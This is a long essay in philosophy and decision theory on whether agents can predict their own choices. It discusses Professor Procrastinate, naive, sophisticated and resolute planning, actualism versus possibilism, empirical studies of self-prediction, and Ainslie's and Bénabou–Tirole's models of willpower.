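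The philosopher Frederic Schick disagrees, arguing that people can agonise over a future act in advance, so it is already an option for them and they cannot be certain whether they will do it. Rabinowicz replies with a game in which a player can stop at once, leaving both players with 9. If she continues, the other player can either end the game with nothing for either of them or give her one last move, in which she chooses between 10 each and nothing each. It is worth continuing only if she is at least 90% sure that they will end up with 10 each. That depends partly on her own last move, so she has to predict that move to decide whether to continue.

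Schick is right that a future choice is still up to the agent. For this reason Vavova thinks that someone who merely predicts her own later conduct overlooks her own agency, although this may not matter if prediction is her only aim. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers the related charge that people who rely on predictions of their own voluntary conduct evade responsibility for it. He answers that imperfect agents are responsible for managing themselves, which seems to require taking account of how they are liable to go wrong, though he thinks there are limits to this. The charge is sometimes fair, as when someone says "I know I'll overspend, so there's no point in making a budget." But a forecast used as a bad excuse need not be circular, and the same forecast would be a good reason to leave a credit card at home.

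The loop can return if Eve can reverse her decision. Suppose she refuses on Saturday but can still ring Clive on Sunday and lend the money. If her refusal is now a past choice, she may count it as evidence against Cassandra. Lending is then worth 0.36, so she should ring him. But then she will have lent the money, as Cassandra said she would. Gaifman's best reply would be that Cassandra's forecast has not failed while Eve can still lend the money, so on Sunday she is still making the same choice. For this purpose, a choice is past only when the agent can no longer reverse it.

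Some agents also can't tell their present choice from their other ones. Rabinowicz mentions the absent-minded driver, an example by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. The driver can't tell whether he has already passed a junction exactly like the one he is approaching. To decide whether to turn off, he may need to estimate what he would do at a later junction. But he expects to reason there as he is reasoning here, so any estimate about the later junction applies equally to this one, and the asymmetry between present and other choices helps him little.

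### Signalling to oneself

Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a person can treat their own future act as "an intellectual problem", but added in a footnote, quoted by Liu and Price, that this is possible "only by dissociating one's future self". Gaifman makes a similar point about signalling to oneself. He thinks it is pointless, and that an agent who does it is best understood as two people with the same payoff. His example is the film *Breathless*, in which a woman turns her lover in to the police to convince herself that she does not love him. He says that the more common case of choosing something to preserve one's self-image also marks "a certain cleavage in the agent's unity".

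He also suggests a milder interpretation, in which the signal is meant for the agent's later self. Suppose the woman with the bicycle rides through the rain today so that next week she will remember the ride and conclude that she is hardy, much as her husband might. This fits the exception for signalling to others, and it only requires dividing the person into an earlier and a later self. Someone who wants to convince herself at the moment of choosing is in a stranger position, because the person she is trying to impress already knows why she is doing it.

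### The lost forecast

If an agent may forecast its future choices but not its present one, it must lose any forecast of a choice when the time comes to make it. For example, the woman might think on Monday that she is 80% likely to catch the bus on Friday. On the strong thesis, she must lose this forecast when she starts to deliberate on Friday, although her evidence is the same. Rabinowicz asks how this loss can be explained.

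Levi answers that she must "contract" her beliefs, which means withdrawing the forecast in order to choose. But he also held that an inquirer must justify any change of view by showing that it serves the goals of the inquiry. Hájek doubts that Levi can justify withdrawing the forecast by this standard, or restoring it after she has deliberated. An 80% forecast already leaves both options open, since only certainty would close one, so she does not need to withdraw it for that purpose. Levi's 2007 distinction between an agent who is deciding and one who can only predict does not solve the problem, because the woman's role has changed without any change in her evidence.

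Hájek also objects that the woman violates Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, under which a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. On Monday she knows that she will have no credence while she deliberates on Friday, so she has nothing to average. Liu and Price reply that anyone who takes time to think will break the principle in this way, including Miss Marple if she knows before lunch that new evidence is coming. This seems a fair answer to the objection about Reflection, but it doesn't explain the woman's loss.

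Rabinowicz suggests a better answer for Levi, in which the decision maker keeps the forecast but doesn't use it to choose. If the mind has fairly separate modules for forming beliefs and making choices, the forecast can stay in the first without reaching the second. Huw Price similarly proposes that credences about one's present choice are "muted" during deliberation. Hájek describes this as a mental clutch, which disconnects the credence from action. He objects that if a credence is defined by what it does, a muted one may not be a credence. If it is still a credence, the strong thesis is false.

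Rabinowicz is not convinced either, because he sees no need to screen off a forecast that does no harm. Gaifman's principle gives a reason to screen it off, and Eve's case shows that a forecast of one's own choice can do harm. The principle excludes a forecast only from the reasons for the choice it predicts, so someone choosing between jobs at two universities can still use her forecast of that choice to decide whether to renew her lease. If she had withdrawn the forecast, as Levi recommends, she would have no basis for deciding about the lease.

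Gaifman himself went further and concluded that a deliberating agent should not even estimate how likely it is to choose an option. But he also wrote that probabilities for one's own acts are harmless if they do not affect the deliberation, and his argument supports only this weaker claim.

Gaifman also suggests that we can think of people who estimate their own pending decisions, for example about a job offer, as having handed the decision to a "partner" who acts on feeling and whose habits they know well. This description fits someone who is waiting to see which way she leans, but it fits poorly if she means to weigh the salary against the move and simply knows how she usually decides such things. Gaifman admits that the line between deliberation and intuition is often "hopelessly blurred", and allows theorists to draw it arbitrarily if they have to. That makes it too easy to redescribe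 any awkward case as delegation.

One of Hájek's cases shows the difference between withdrawing a forecast and screening it off. Suppose a woman reads an anonymous account of someone's job offer, options, values and habits, and concludes that this person is 70% likely to accept. She then discovers that the account is about her. If deliberating means withdrawing the forecast, she loses it just when she has learned something more. If she only has to screen it off, she can still think that she is 70% likely to accept, but her reasons for accepting have to come from the job, not the forecast.

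## Planning around one's own later choices

An agent that can forecast its later choices still has to decide what to do about the forecast. Philosophers often discuss this with the example of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith, then Holly Goldman, introduced it in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. A journal invites the professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it. But he knows that if he accepts, he will put the review off and never write it, and that if he declines, the journal will find someone almost as good.

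Suppose he accepts or declines at time 1, writes or doesn't write at time 2, and lives with the results at time 3. The effort of writing has a value of -8 for him at time 2, and the credit he gets for it has a value of 12 at time 3. If he accepts and doesn't write, he loses 2 at time 3, when the editor gives up on him. If he declines, he gets 0. At each time, he gives full weight to what happens then and half weight to everything later.

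| | Value to him at time 1 | Value to him at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and write | (−8 + 12) / 2 = 2 | −8 + 12/2 = −2 |
| Accept and fail to write | −2/2 = −1 | −2/2 = −1 |
| Decline | 0 | no longer available |

At time 1 the effort and the credit are both in the future, so he halves both, and the review looks worth writing. At time 2 the effort is immediate, so he no longer halves it, and he would rather let the editor down. He has learned nothing about the book or himself since time 1.

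Impatience alone would not produce this change of mind. Suppose he halved the value of an outcome for each step of delay, so that at time 1 he counted outcomes at time 2 at a half and those at time 3 at a quarter. At time 1, accepting and writing would be worth −8/2 + 12/4 = −1 to him, and accepting and failing would be worth −2/4 = −0.5. He would prefer failing to writing from the start, and he would decline. The reversal happens because he sharply distinguishes now from later when he values outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in a similar way. They prefer a large later reward to a small earlier one while both are distant, then switch when the small one gets close.

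### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and ignores the forecast. The naive professor accepts at time 1 because accepting and then writing looks best to him. At time 2 he compares −2 for writing with −1 for not writing, and doesn't write. He ends up with the outcome he valued at −1, when he could have had 0 by declining.

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them, working backwards from the last one. The professor predicts that he would fail to write at time 2, so he evaluates accepting as accepting and then failing to write. At time 1 that outcome is worth −1 to him, so he declines. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) gives the classic account of this approach in economics. Strotz called it consistent planning, in which the agent chooses the best plan among those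 it will actually follow.

A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it. The resolute professor accepts at time 1 and writes at time 2, which gives him the outcome he valued at 2. But at time 2 he values writing at −2 and could have −1 instead, so by his values at that time, resoluteness leaves him worse off by 1.

The sophisticated professor was certain that he would fail. If he instead thinks he will write with probability *p*, the expected utility of accepting at time 1 is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is more than 1/3. A professor who has written two of the last five reviews he promised, and expects to continue at that rate, should therefore accept, while one who has written only one of the last five should decline. Levi's ban on such probabilities does not apply here, since writing is a later choice.

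The same kind of calculation can favour starting something one will probably not finish. White imagines that Green has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green expects that if he goes in to confess, he will turn round and walk out without saying a word. Going in may still be right if confessing matters enough and a failed attempt would do little harm.

### Changing what the later self will do

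So far the professor has taken his later choice as given. He could also try to change it in advance, which Strotz called *precommitment*. For example, he could give a friend some money at time 1 and tell her to donate it to a cause he dislikes if he hasn't finished the review by time 3.

If the penalty takes an extra *x* from him at time 3, failing is worth −(2 + *x*)/2 to him at time 2. He will write only if this is lower than −2, so *x* must be more than 2. With a penalty of 3, failing is worth −2.5, so he writes and never incurs the penalty. Accepting is then worth 2 to him at time 1, as he originally hoped, and he would be willing to give up almost 2 immediately to set up the penalty.

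A penalty of 1 would be worse than no penalty if it persuaded him to accept. At time 2, failing would be worth −1.5, still better than writing, so he would fail and incur the penalty too. It may be easier to make the work less unpleasant. If he could reduce the effort from 8 to just under 7, perhaps by borrowing a quiet office, he would write without any penalty. This change is smaller than the penalty he would need, because at time 2 he feels the effort in full but halves the penalty.

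Many everyday arrangements work like the friend with the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is someone who always means to save for retirement but ends up spending the money. She might join a scheme at work that takes the savings out of her pay, charges her for early withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. If she hates breaking promises, promising a friend that she will save might be enough. Odysseus went further when he had his crew tie him to the mast, because this made him unable to act on his later choice rather than giving him a reason to choose differently.

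An agent can also try to change how it will see the later choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested letting an act stand for others like it, so that skipping this review comes to mean skipping every review. This might keep the professor at his desk even though one missed review does little harm. Nozick's suggestion is close to the idea that successive selves bargain with each other.

Hieronymi points out that something is still wrong even when such a strategy works. A parent who thinks she should let her child cry, but knows she will give in, can leave the child with her partner. If all were well, she could decide now to let the child cry and count on herself to do it. Instead, she has to plan around her later decision as if someone else were going to make it. Hieronymi regards this as an ordinary kind of weakness of will, which calls for a good strategy.

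### Keeping to a plan without a penalty

The resolute professor does not need a friend or a mast to hold him to his plan. The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argued that his way of choosing is the rational one. In their view, being rational means following the method of deliberation that best serves one's concerns, even if it sometimes requires an act that does not best serve them. Judged at time 1, the resolute method gives the professor 2, the sophisticated method 0 and the naive method −1.

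Many people think this argument proves too much, because of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She is paid in the morning and keeps the money whether or not she drinks. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that if she did well to adopt the plan, she should go through with it. To their critics, it seems absurd for her to make herself ill when she gains nothing by it.

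The professor has a better reason to keep to his plan than the woman in Kavka's puzzle has to drink the toxin. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, thinks that planners should consider how they will see things when the plan is over. At time 3 the professor will be glad he wrote the review, whatever authority the plan itself has over him, whereas drinking the toxin will only have made the woman ill. Resoluteness is therefore much easier to defend in cases of temptation than in Kavka's puzzle.

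But the professor can be convinced by a good argument for being resolute without becoming resolute. If he would abandon the plan at time 2 however firmly he adopted it, then accepting because of the plan is still naive choice. Hieronymi mentions a gambler described by Jean-Paul Sartre who makes the same mistake, treating his decision as if it could settle the future without any further effort from him.

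### Choosing a plan and choosing step by step

The professor might try to avoid the problem by choosing between whole plans at time 1. He would compare "accept and write", "accept and fail" and "decline", and choose the first. Decision theorists call a list of complete plans the *normal form* of a problem, and a tree of successive choices its *extensive form*. The economist Peter Hammond argued that if acts matter only for their consequences, the two forms should lead to the same behaviour, because the same consequences are available in both.

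Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, disagreed. An agent at the first stage of a tree may have an option that is certain to lead to another choice. If the professor accepts, he will certainly have to choose at time 2 between writing and failing to write, but he can't make that choice at time 1. So "accept and write" fails Levi's test for an option, since the professor can't be sure that his choice would take effect. One can therefore agree with Hammond that only consequences matter and still deny that the two forms are equivalent, because they give the agent different options.

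This is right about the professor, but Levi's standard is hard to apply consistently. Catching a bus also takes several steps, and someone could change their mind on the way to the stop. If every possible change of mind started a new choice, hardly anything worth doing would count as an option. In practice we count catching the bus as one option because we rarely abandon it halfway. By that measure, "accept and write" would be an option for a professor who reliably finished what he started.

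In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz asks when a plan that is rational to choose as a whole is also rational to carry out one step at a time. He considers agents whose basic desires stay the same and who learn nothing relevant about the world between their choices. He works within causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for.

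Schwarz thinks a rational plan should be best *given its own adoption*, meaning that an agent certain of following it would find no other plan better. Suppose the plan "A, then B" passes this test, and the agent has now done A. It has learned nothing new, because it was already assuming that it would do A. If some other act C were now better than B, then "A, then C" would have been the better plan from the start, and "A, then B" would have failed the test. So B is still best. Schwarz gives a similar argument for the first step, but that argument also requires the agent to know what it would do after each alternative to A.

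The professor's plan passes the test at time 1. If he is certain that he will write, accepting and writing is worth 2, and no other plan is worth more. But at time 2, failing is better than writing, even though "accept and fail" was not the better plan at time 1. The argument doesn't apply to him because he has changed how much he minds the effort. This suggests that his problem comes from his shifting values, not simply from having to choose twice.

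Even with stable values, choosing a whole plan can give a different result from choosing step by step. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent can take a closed box, take that box and an empty one, or toss a coin to decide between these options. The closed box contains $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that the agent would choose to take only that box. The predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. Before opening the box, the agent has to bet on whether the predictor got the number of boxes right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

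An agent choosing step by step can take one box, be sure that it contains $100, and then bet on "right", for a total of $125. It has no reason to take both boxes, because it expects to bet on "right" either way and would lose that bet if it took both. An agent choosing a whole plan can change both acts together. If it were certain of the $125 plan, it would be certain that the box contained $100, and would see that taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" would bring $175. But it can't settle on that plan either, since the predictor would have foreseen it. The only plan that remains best once the agent is certain of adopting it is to toss the coin and bet on "wrong", which is worth $75 on average.

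Having control over both choices at once therefore leaves the agent worse off, because the predictor responds to how it chooses. Schwarz says such situations are clearly unusual. The result also depends on assuming that an agent with several self-supporting choices must take the best one. If the agent may take any of them, it can also carry out the coin plan step by step.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied with a harder case. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the order A, B, C, A. A reliable predictor has already predicted which box the agent will end up with. It has left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100 in the remaining one. No plan to swap makes sense at the start, since the agent could pick the second box straight away and save $60. But once the agent has picked a box, the next one is worth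 $100 more, whether the predictor expected it to keep its box or to swap, so paying $60 to swap looks $40 better than keeping the box. Schwarz answered that the agent has no stable choice and may have to randomise, in which case it learns something new along the way. He admitted that the case was "still worrying".

### Whether the forecast excuses the professor

Declining seems sensible for a professor who can't arrange a penalty or rely on his resolve. It can also seem too easy, because he could accept and write the review, and only his own later choice would stop him. If he may decline because he predicts that he will behave badly, his bad habits excuse him from a duty. Moral philosophers disagree about whether he ought to decline. They rank the outcomes by how good they are, without the professor's halving, but the order is the same. Accepting and writing the review is best, declining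 is second, and accepting but not writing it is worst.

*Actualists* say the professor ought to decline, because they think an agent ought to do whatever would turn out best given how the agent would go on to behave. *Possibilists* say he ought to accept, because they think an agent ought to do an act if it is part of the best series of acts the agent *can* perform over its life, and the professor can both accept and write.

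Possibilism awkwardly implies that the professor ought to accept, even though he will bring about the worst of the three outcomes if he does. The harm is small for a book review, but it would be serious if someone's career depended on it. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but also a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write.

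A related objection is that a friend who knows the professor well should surely tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, answers that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This is a fair answer for the friend, but it helps the professor less when he has to advise himself, because he can't easily follow advice he believes is false.

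The best objection to actualism is that it can approve of terrible acts that the agent could easily avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could refrain from killing on both days. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today, because he would otherwise choose to kill ten tomorrow. On their view, the professor also loses his duty to accept because he is disposed to neglect it.

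Jackson and Pargetter tried to keep something from both views. In a passage quoted by *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate how to evaluate an option from which options to compare. The professor ought to decline if we compare accepting with declining, but he ought to accept and write if we compare the longer courses of action. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of how he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would have no obligation to decline.

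This is ingenious, but it means that the professor has an obligation to accept and write even though he has no obligation to accept. It also leaves unclear which of the two obligations he should act on when he answers the editor.

### A force of nature or a partner

Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, takes an intermediate position on whether an agent should treat its later self as something it can only predict, like a hurricane, or as a partner it can rely on. His answer depends on whether the agent can ensure the later act by having the right attitudes now, such as a firm intention.

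He illustrates this with a driver stuck behind a slow truck, much like Rabinowicz's motorist. If the driver accelerates and changes lanes, he will get to work on time and keep his job. If he does only one of these, he will crash. If he does neither, he will be late and lose his job. He is so frustrated that he has decided to ram the truck, so if he accelerated, he would not change lanes. Actualists who treat his failure to change lanes as fixed have to say that he should not accelerate. But he could form a better intention at once and would then steer as readily as he would accelerate, so he should not treat his steering as something outside his control, like a hurricane.

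The same test applies to the professor. If an intention formed at time 1 would get him to write, he may not use his habits as an excuse, and he ought to accept. If he would fail whatever he intended, he should plan around that failure and decline. Portmore also requires that the attitudes that would ensure the act be permissible. Suppose a man could make himself eat a healthy dinner only by irrationally convincing himself that a pizza would kill him. He has no obligation to believe that, so at that point he has no obligation to eat the healthy dinner.

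This view, known as *securitism*, explains why resoluteness matters morally as well as practically. Critics, including Vessel (2015) in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, object that it still lets sufficiently stubborn bad dispositions cancel obligations. Jacob Ross illustrates the objection with the case of Sally, a good person whom kidnappers will corrupt. Nothing she can intend today will stop her from killing at least one person in five years, although when the day comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. On Portmore's view, her best course as of today includes killing exactly one person, but on the day she ought to kill nobody. Supporters can reply that today's verdict concerns only what Sally can secure today. This makes the verdict less alarming, though it is still strange to say that a future murder is part of what she may do.

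Actualists and possibilists usually assume that there is a fact about what the professor would freely do if he accepted. *Probabilism* develops an alternative for people who think a free choice requires an open future. If there is no such fact yet, the professor can only ask how likely he is to write. He again needs a threshold like the 1/3 in the example, but the moral threshold would depend on what was at stake for everyone, not just for him.

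### Coping and giving in

White considers two worries about letting a forecast justify declining. One comes from the philosopher David Enoch. If someone says that you ought to save a drowning child, "but I'm not gonna" is not an adequate reply. White agrees, because what people have reason to do now can't depend on what they are willing to do now. But their unwillingness at a later time may still be relevant. The professor can decline because he would not write the review next month, but not simply because he doesn't feel like accepting.

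Marušić raises a different worry, which he calls *epistemic evasion*. If it is up to the professor whether he writes, he should decide by considering the reasons for writing. He would be treating the question as if it were not up to him if he settled it by looking at his record. White replies that the professor is only admitting that he can't settle it *yet*. The professor can believe that any resolution he makes today would collapse and still accept that the failure would be his own doing and that he would be to blame.

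White then compares two cases. In one, a person would like to call their mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel if they do, so they send an email instead. In the other, a man called Pierre has learned a friend's embarrassing secret. He is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out eventually, so he tells it now, while it will impress a popular crowd. Both choose the second-best course because they expect to fail at the best one. Yet the first person seems to be coping responsibly with a fault, while Pierre seems to be giving in to his.

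White explains the difference by the reasons that support each second-best course. The reason to send the email is that it spares the mother's feelings, which is also why a kind phone call would have been best. Popularity is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret now instead of later, but it was equally a reason to tell it instead of keeping it, and loyalty to his friend had already outweighed it. White's *anti-opportunism constraint* excludes such reasons. An agent may take a second-best course only if the reasons that don't count against the best course are enough to justify the second-best one, given the risk of failure.

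The professor passes this test if he declines so as not to let the editor down, because that is also a reason for writing the review. But suppose he has accepted, and the review will take two weekends. He spends the first at the beach because he will probably waste the second anyway. The pleasure of the beach was never a good enough reason not to write the review, and predicting that he will fail doesn't make it a better one. He would be coping if he wrote to the editor on Friday so that she could find someone else.

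Hieronymi accepts most of this but finds a slightly different fault. White objects to Pierre's attitude, because he treats his disloyalty as an opportunity, whereas Hieronymi objects to the reasons he acts on, which he himself would consider poor reasons for telling the secret later. Both allow a different Pierre to tell the secret now, in harmless company, if he would otherwise blurt it out when it could ruin his friend's reputation.

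The most serious objection to the constraint is that it can make things worse. If Pierre will betray his friend anyway, the friend gains little from a delay, and Pierre, or someone he could have cheered up with the story, loses out. White admits that a betrayal with some benefit would be better than one with none, but denies that this gives Pierre a good reason to choose it. His position is most convincing when the forecast is uncertain. A professor who works through the first weekend keeps the review possible, and he may work through the second after all. If he were certain to waste the second weekend, it would be harder to explain why he should work through the first.

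White also describes a case that his constraint does not cover. Patty is trying to give up smoking, but she keeps an almost full pack of cigarettes because she will probably start again and would then save $10. The constraint allows her to keep the pack, since saving money is no reason against quitting, but keeping it makes her more likely to fail. White considers a further rule giving priority to acts that support an agent's resolve, and is unsure whether it is needed. Ordinary expected utility may be enough here. Throwing the pack away costs Patty at most $10. If it raises her chance of quitting by even one percentage point, she should throw it away as long as quitting is worth more than $1,000 to her.

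## Forecasts of oneself that are wrong or that change the choice

Sophisticated choice works only as well as the forecasts it relies on, and people may be wrong about what they will do later. A forecast can also change the choice it predicts, as when someone stops trying because they expect to fail.

### How well people predict themselves

The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked people to predict how generously they and others would act, then compared the predictions with what people did. In one experiment, they asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive, and how many of their classmates would. About 250 students answered, a month before the drive, according to the news report *Science behind holier than thou* (2010). After the drive, the researchers asked the class who had bought one. The table gives the results of this experiment and two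 others from *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013), and of a fourth from *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001).

| | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
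| Donate from a $5 fee | about $2.50 | $1.80 | $1.53 |

(In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.)

Only 13 students faced the real choice in the last row, since donations totaled $19.89 and averaged $1.53. But in every row, people were roughly right about others and much too generous about themselves. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, trace part of the difference to base rates, meaning how often people in general do something. Their participants readily used base rates to predict others but were unwilling to use them to predict themselves.

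The journalist Benedict Carey reports that the 43% who bought daffodils came from the same students who had made the forecasts. So at most 43 of every 83 students who said they would buy a daffodil did so, or 52%, and the share was that high only if every buyer had predicted buying one. A student who expects to buy one, and knows nothing else about how she differs from her classmates, should put her chance at no more than about half.

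The decision maker might object, like Hájek, that she has more evidence about herself than an observer has. In one of Dunning's voting studies, the extra evidence improved predictions only slightly. Students who had learned five facts about another student's attitude to the election predicted whether that student would vote almost as well as the student did. The correlation with actual voting was 0.48 for the observers' predictions and 0.51 for the students' own. The students' own forecasts helped to separate voters from non-voters but were too high overall.

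People seem to make this mistake because they predict from their intentions. In *On the psychology of self-prediction*, Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014) describe an earlier experiment in which researchers asked people how likely they were to take part in a later survey. The researchers told some people that their help was crucial to a student's project, and others that it was merely helpful. The first group had stronger intentions and made higher forecasts, but was not much more likely to take part. A reminder just before the survey changed what people did but hardly changed their forecasts. Poon and colleagues also tested whether the mistake comes from forgetting about obstacles, for example by asking shoppers leaving a hardware store to think about what might delay their project, but found no support for this explanation. People can list the obstacles and still give too much weight to how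 much they want to do the task.

This looks like the transparency that Liu and Price described. The student hears "Will you buy a daffodil next month?" as "Is buying a daffodil a good idea?" and answers that question. This does no harm when she is making the choice now, but when the choice is a month away, she is treating her later self's decision as already made.

*Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) found that people from individualist cultures overestimated their own generosity, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. In one study, children at a summer school in Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give away. Children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while children from countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted.

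People can also predict that they will behave worse than they do. Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, reports that Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad replicated a different experiment, on cheating in a maths task. With 1,839 participants in Canada and 1,381 in the United States, they confirmed that people cheat much less on this task than people predict they would. The error did not appear on another test of honesty. Participants expected others to cheat even more than they would themselves, so their guesses about others would have forecast their own behaviour on the maths task less accurately than their guesses about themselves.

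Dunning recommends asking what other people are likely to do, or having someone who knows us a little make the forecast. The cheating results suggest that it is safer to use a record of what people did than an opinion about them. One's own record is better still if it is long enough. The professor who has written one of his last five reviews should start from a 1/5 chance of writing the next, however determined he feels this time. Vavova's marathon runner should also start from her own record. Feeling committed is a poor reason to expect to do better than that record, since most of the people who failed to buy daffodils presumably felt committed too.

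An accurate forecast may still do harm. *Predictions on the go* describes an experiment in which people assigned to make optimistic forecasts about a project finished it earlier than those assigned to make pessimistic ones. If the professor bases his forecast on his record instead of his hopes, he may become less likely to write the review.

### When one lapse puts the whole series at stake

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that this kind of feedback is how willpower works. He starts from the claim that people and other animals discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*. *'Free Will' as Recursive Self-Prediction* (Ainslie, 2009) gives a formula in which a reward worth *V* immediately is worth *V*/(1 + *k* × delay) when delayed, where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and a dieter would value a dessert at 6 and the benefit of skipping it at 10 if each were immediate,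 but the benefit comes a day after the dessert. The night before, the dessert is worth 6/2 = 3 to her and the benefit 10/3, about 3.3, so she plans to skip the dessert. When she can eat it, the dessert is worth 6 and the benefit 10/2 = 5, so she prefers the dessert.

In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, Ainslie (2009) argues that a dieter can resist a piece of chocolate if she sees tonight's choice as a test case for her diet. One piece makes no detectable difference to her weight, but if she eats it, she loses the expectation that she will stick to the diet.

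Suppose, for simplicity, that she gives half weight to everything after tonight, as the professor did. Resisting tonight still leaves her 6 − 5 = 1 worse off. Each later evening on which she resists is worth (10 − 6)/2 = 2 to her now. So she should resist tonight only if doing so raises the expected number of later evenings on which she resists by more than 1/2. If she expects to resist on six of the next ten evenings whatever she does tonight, she should eat the dessert. If she expects to resist on six of them after resisting tonight but only five after eating, resisting leaves her 2 − 1 = 1 better off.

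Some experimental evidence supports the first part of this account, that people are more patient when they choose for a whole series. In an experiment Ainslie describes, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a smaller amount of money immediately or a larger amount a week later. Students who chose afresh each week for five weeks were much more likely to take the smaller amount than students who chose for all five weeks at once. Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water showed the same pattern, so the effect does not seem to depend on culture or advice.

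The second part, that merely seeing a choice as a test case can make a person weigh the whole series together, is harder to test. When Kirby and Guastello suggested to students that each weekly choice predicted their later ones, the students became moderately more patient. Ainslie otherwise relies on thought experiments and everyday observations, such as the old advice that one bad precedent weakens the will. The evidence is suggestive, but the students may also have taken the experimenters' suggestion as a hint about which answer was sensible.

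Ainslie compares the successive selves to countries that avoid using nuclear weapons for fear that others will then use them too. A later self can't retaliate against an earlier one, but it can lose confidence in the diet and give up, which does the same damage. Suppose the dieter expects to keep to her diet until her first lapse and to abandon it afterwards. If she has about ten more evenings ahead, a lapse tonight gains her 1 and loses her 20, so she resists. Now suppose she expects to eat dessert every evening whatever she does tonight. Resisting then loses her 1 and gains her nothing, so she eats. With the same tastes, she fulfils whichever expectation she starts with.

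The good expectation holds only if she knows of no last evening. If she knew which evening was the last, she would eat that evening because she would have no later successes to protect. She would then have nothing to protect on the evening before either, and so on back to tonight.

A dieter who guesses that she can resist has more to lose by giving in, which makes her more likely to resist. If she then thinks of an excuse for an exception tonight but suspects she may later judge it a lapse, her confidence in the diet falls, and she has less reason to resist. Because small changes in her expectations can have such large effects, Ainslie concludes that even someone who knew all her incentives could not reliably predict what she would do. He thinks this feedback between expectation and choice also explains sudden cravings. Appetite makes eating more likely, and the prospect of eating increases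 appetite. He expects the effect to be strongest in people with weak to moderate resolve, because people who don't restrain themselves stay satisfied, and people who are sure they won't eat gain nothing from becoming hungry.

### A reputation with oneself

The dieter's lapse could be evidence about later evenings only if she were unsure how strong her will is. In a 2004 model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people have this uncertainty and must infer their willpower from their conduct, because they remember their actions better than how tempted they were. A lapse damages a person's reputation with their later selves, who may then not attempt anything that requires willpower. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, a 2026 essay on conflict between an agent's successive selves, describes the model as an account of how an agent can learn to trust its own commitments.

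Suppose the professor has accepted a review and is now at time 2, where writing it is worth 1 less to him than not writing it. A second journal will soon offer him another review. If he writes this one, he will be confident enough to accept the next; otherwise he will decline it. Let *p* be his actual chance of writing the next one if he accepts it. As before, accepting it is worth 3*p* − 1 to him in advance, and declining is worth 0. Writing the current review to protect his reputation is therefore worthwhile if 3*p* − 1 is more than 1, or if *p* is more than 2/3. Writing it affects whether he accepts the next review, but not his ability to write that one.

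This mechanism can also make people too strict. If the professor has flu, skipping the review is sensible, but a later self that remembers only the missing review may count it as weakness. Bénabou and Tirole used this to explain why some people, such as misers and workaholics, follow rules so rigid that they harm themselves. In a related model by de Font Reaulx (2025), mentioned in the 2026 essay, a person's "night" self keeps commitments made by the "day" self to build a reputation over many rounds. The model has to assume that the same two selves return in every round, although each round represents a different day.

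### Selves that rightly distrust each other

Both models assume some weakness, such as impatience or a poor memory for motives. *Identities as Schelling Fences* gives an example in which the selves do badly even though they are not impatient in this way, want exactly the same thing and predict each other perfectly.

The players in this game are the agent's selves at successive times. Each self sees everything the earlier selves did, picks an action, and has beliefs about how later selves will respond to it. They all want to maximize the total value of the actions over time, with later values discounted at a steady rate that never reverses their preferences. The agent is *locally rational* if no self could raise the expected total, given its beliefs, by choosing differently while the others kept responding in the same way. This is a version of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain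 by changing strategy alone.

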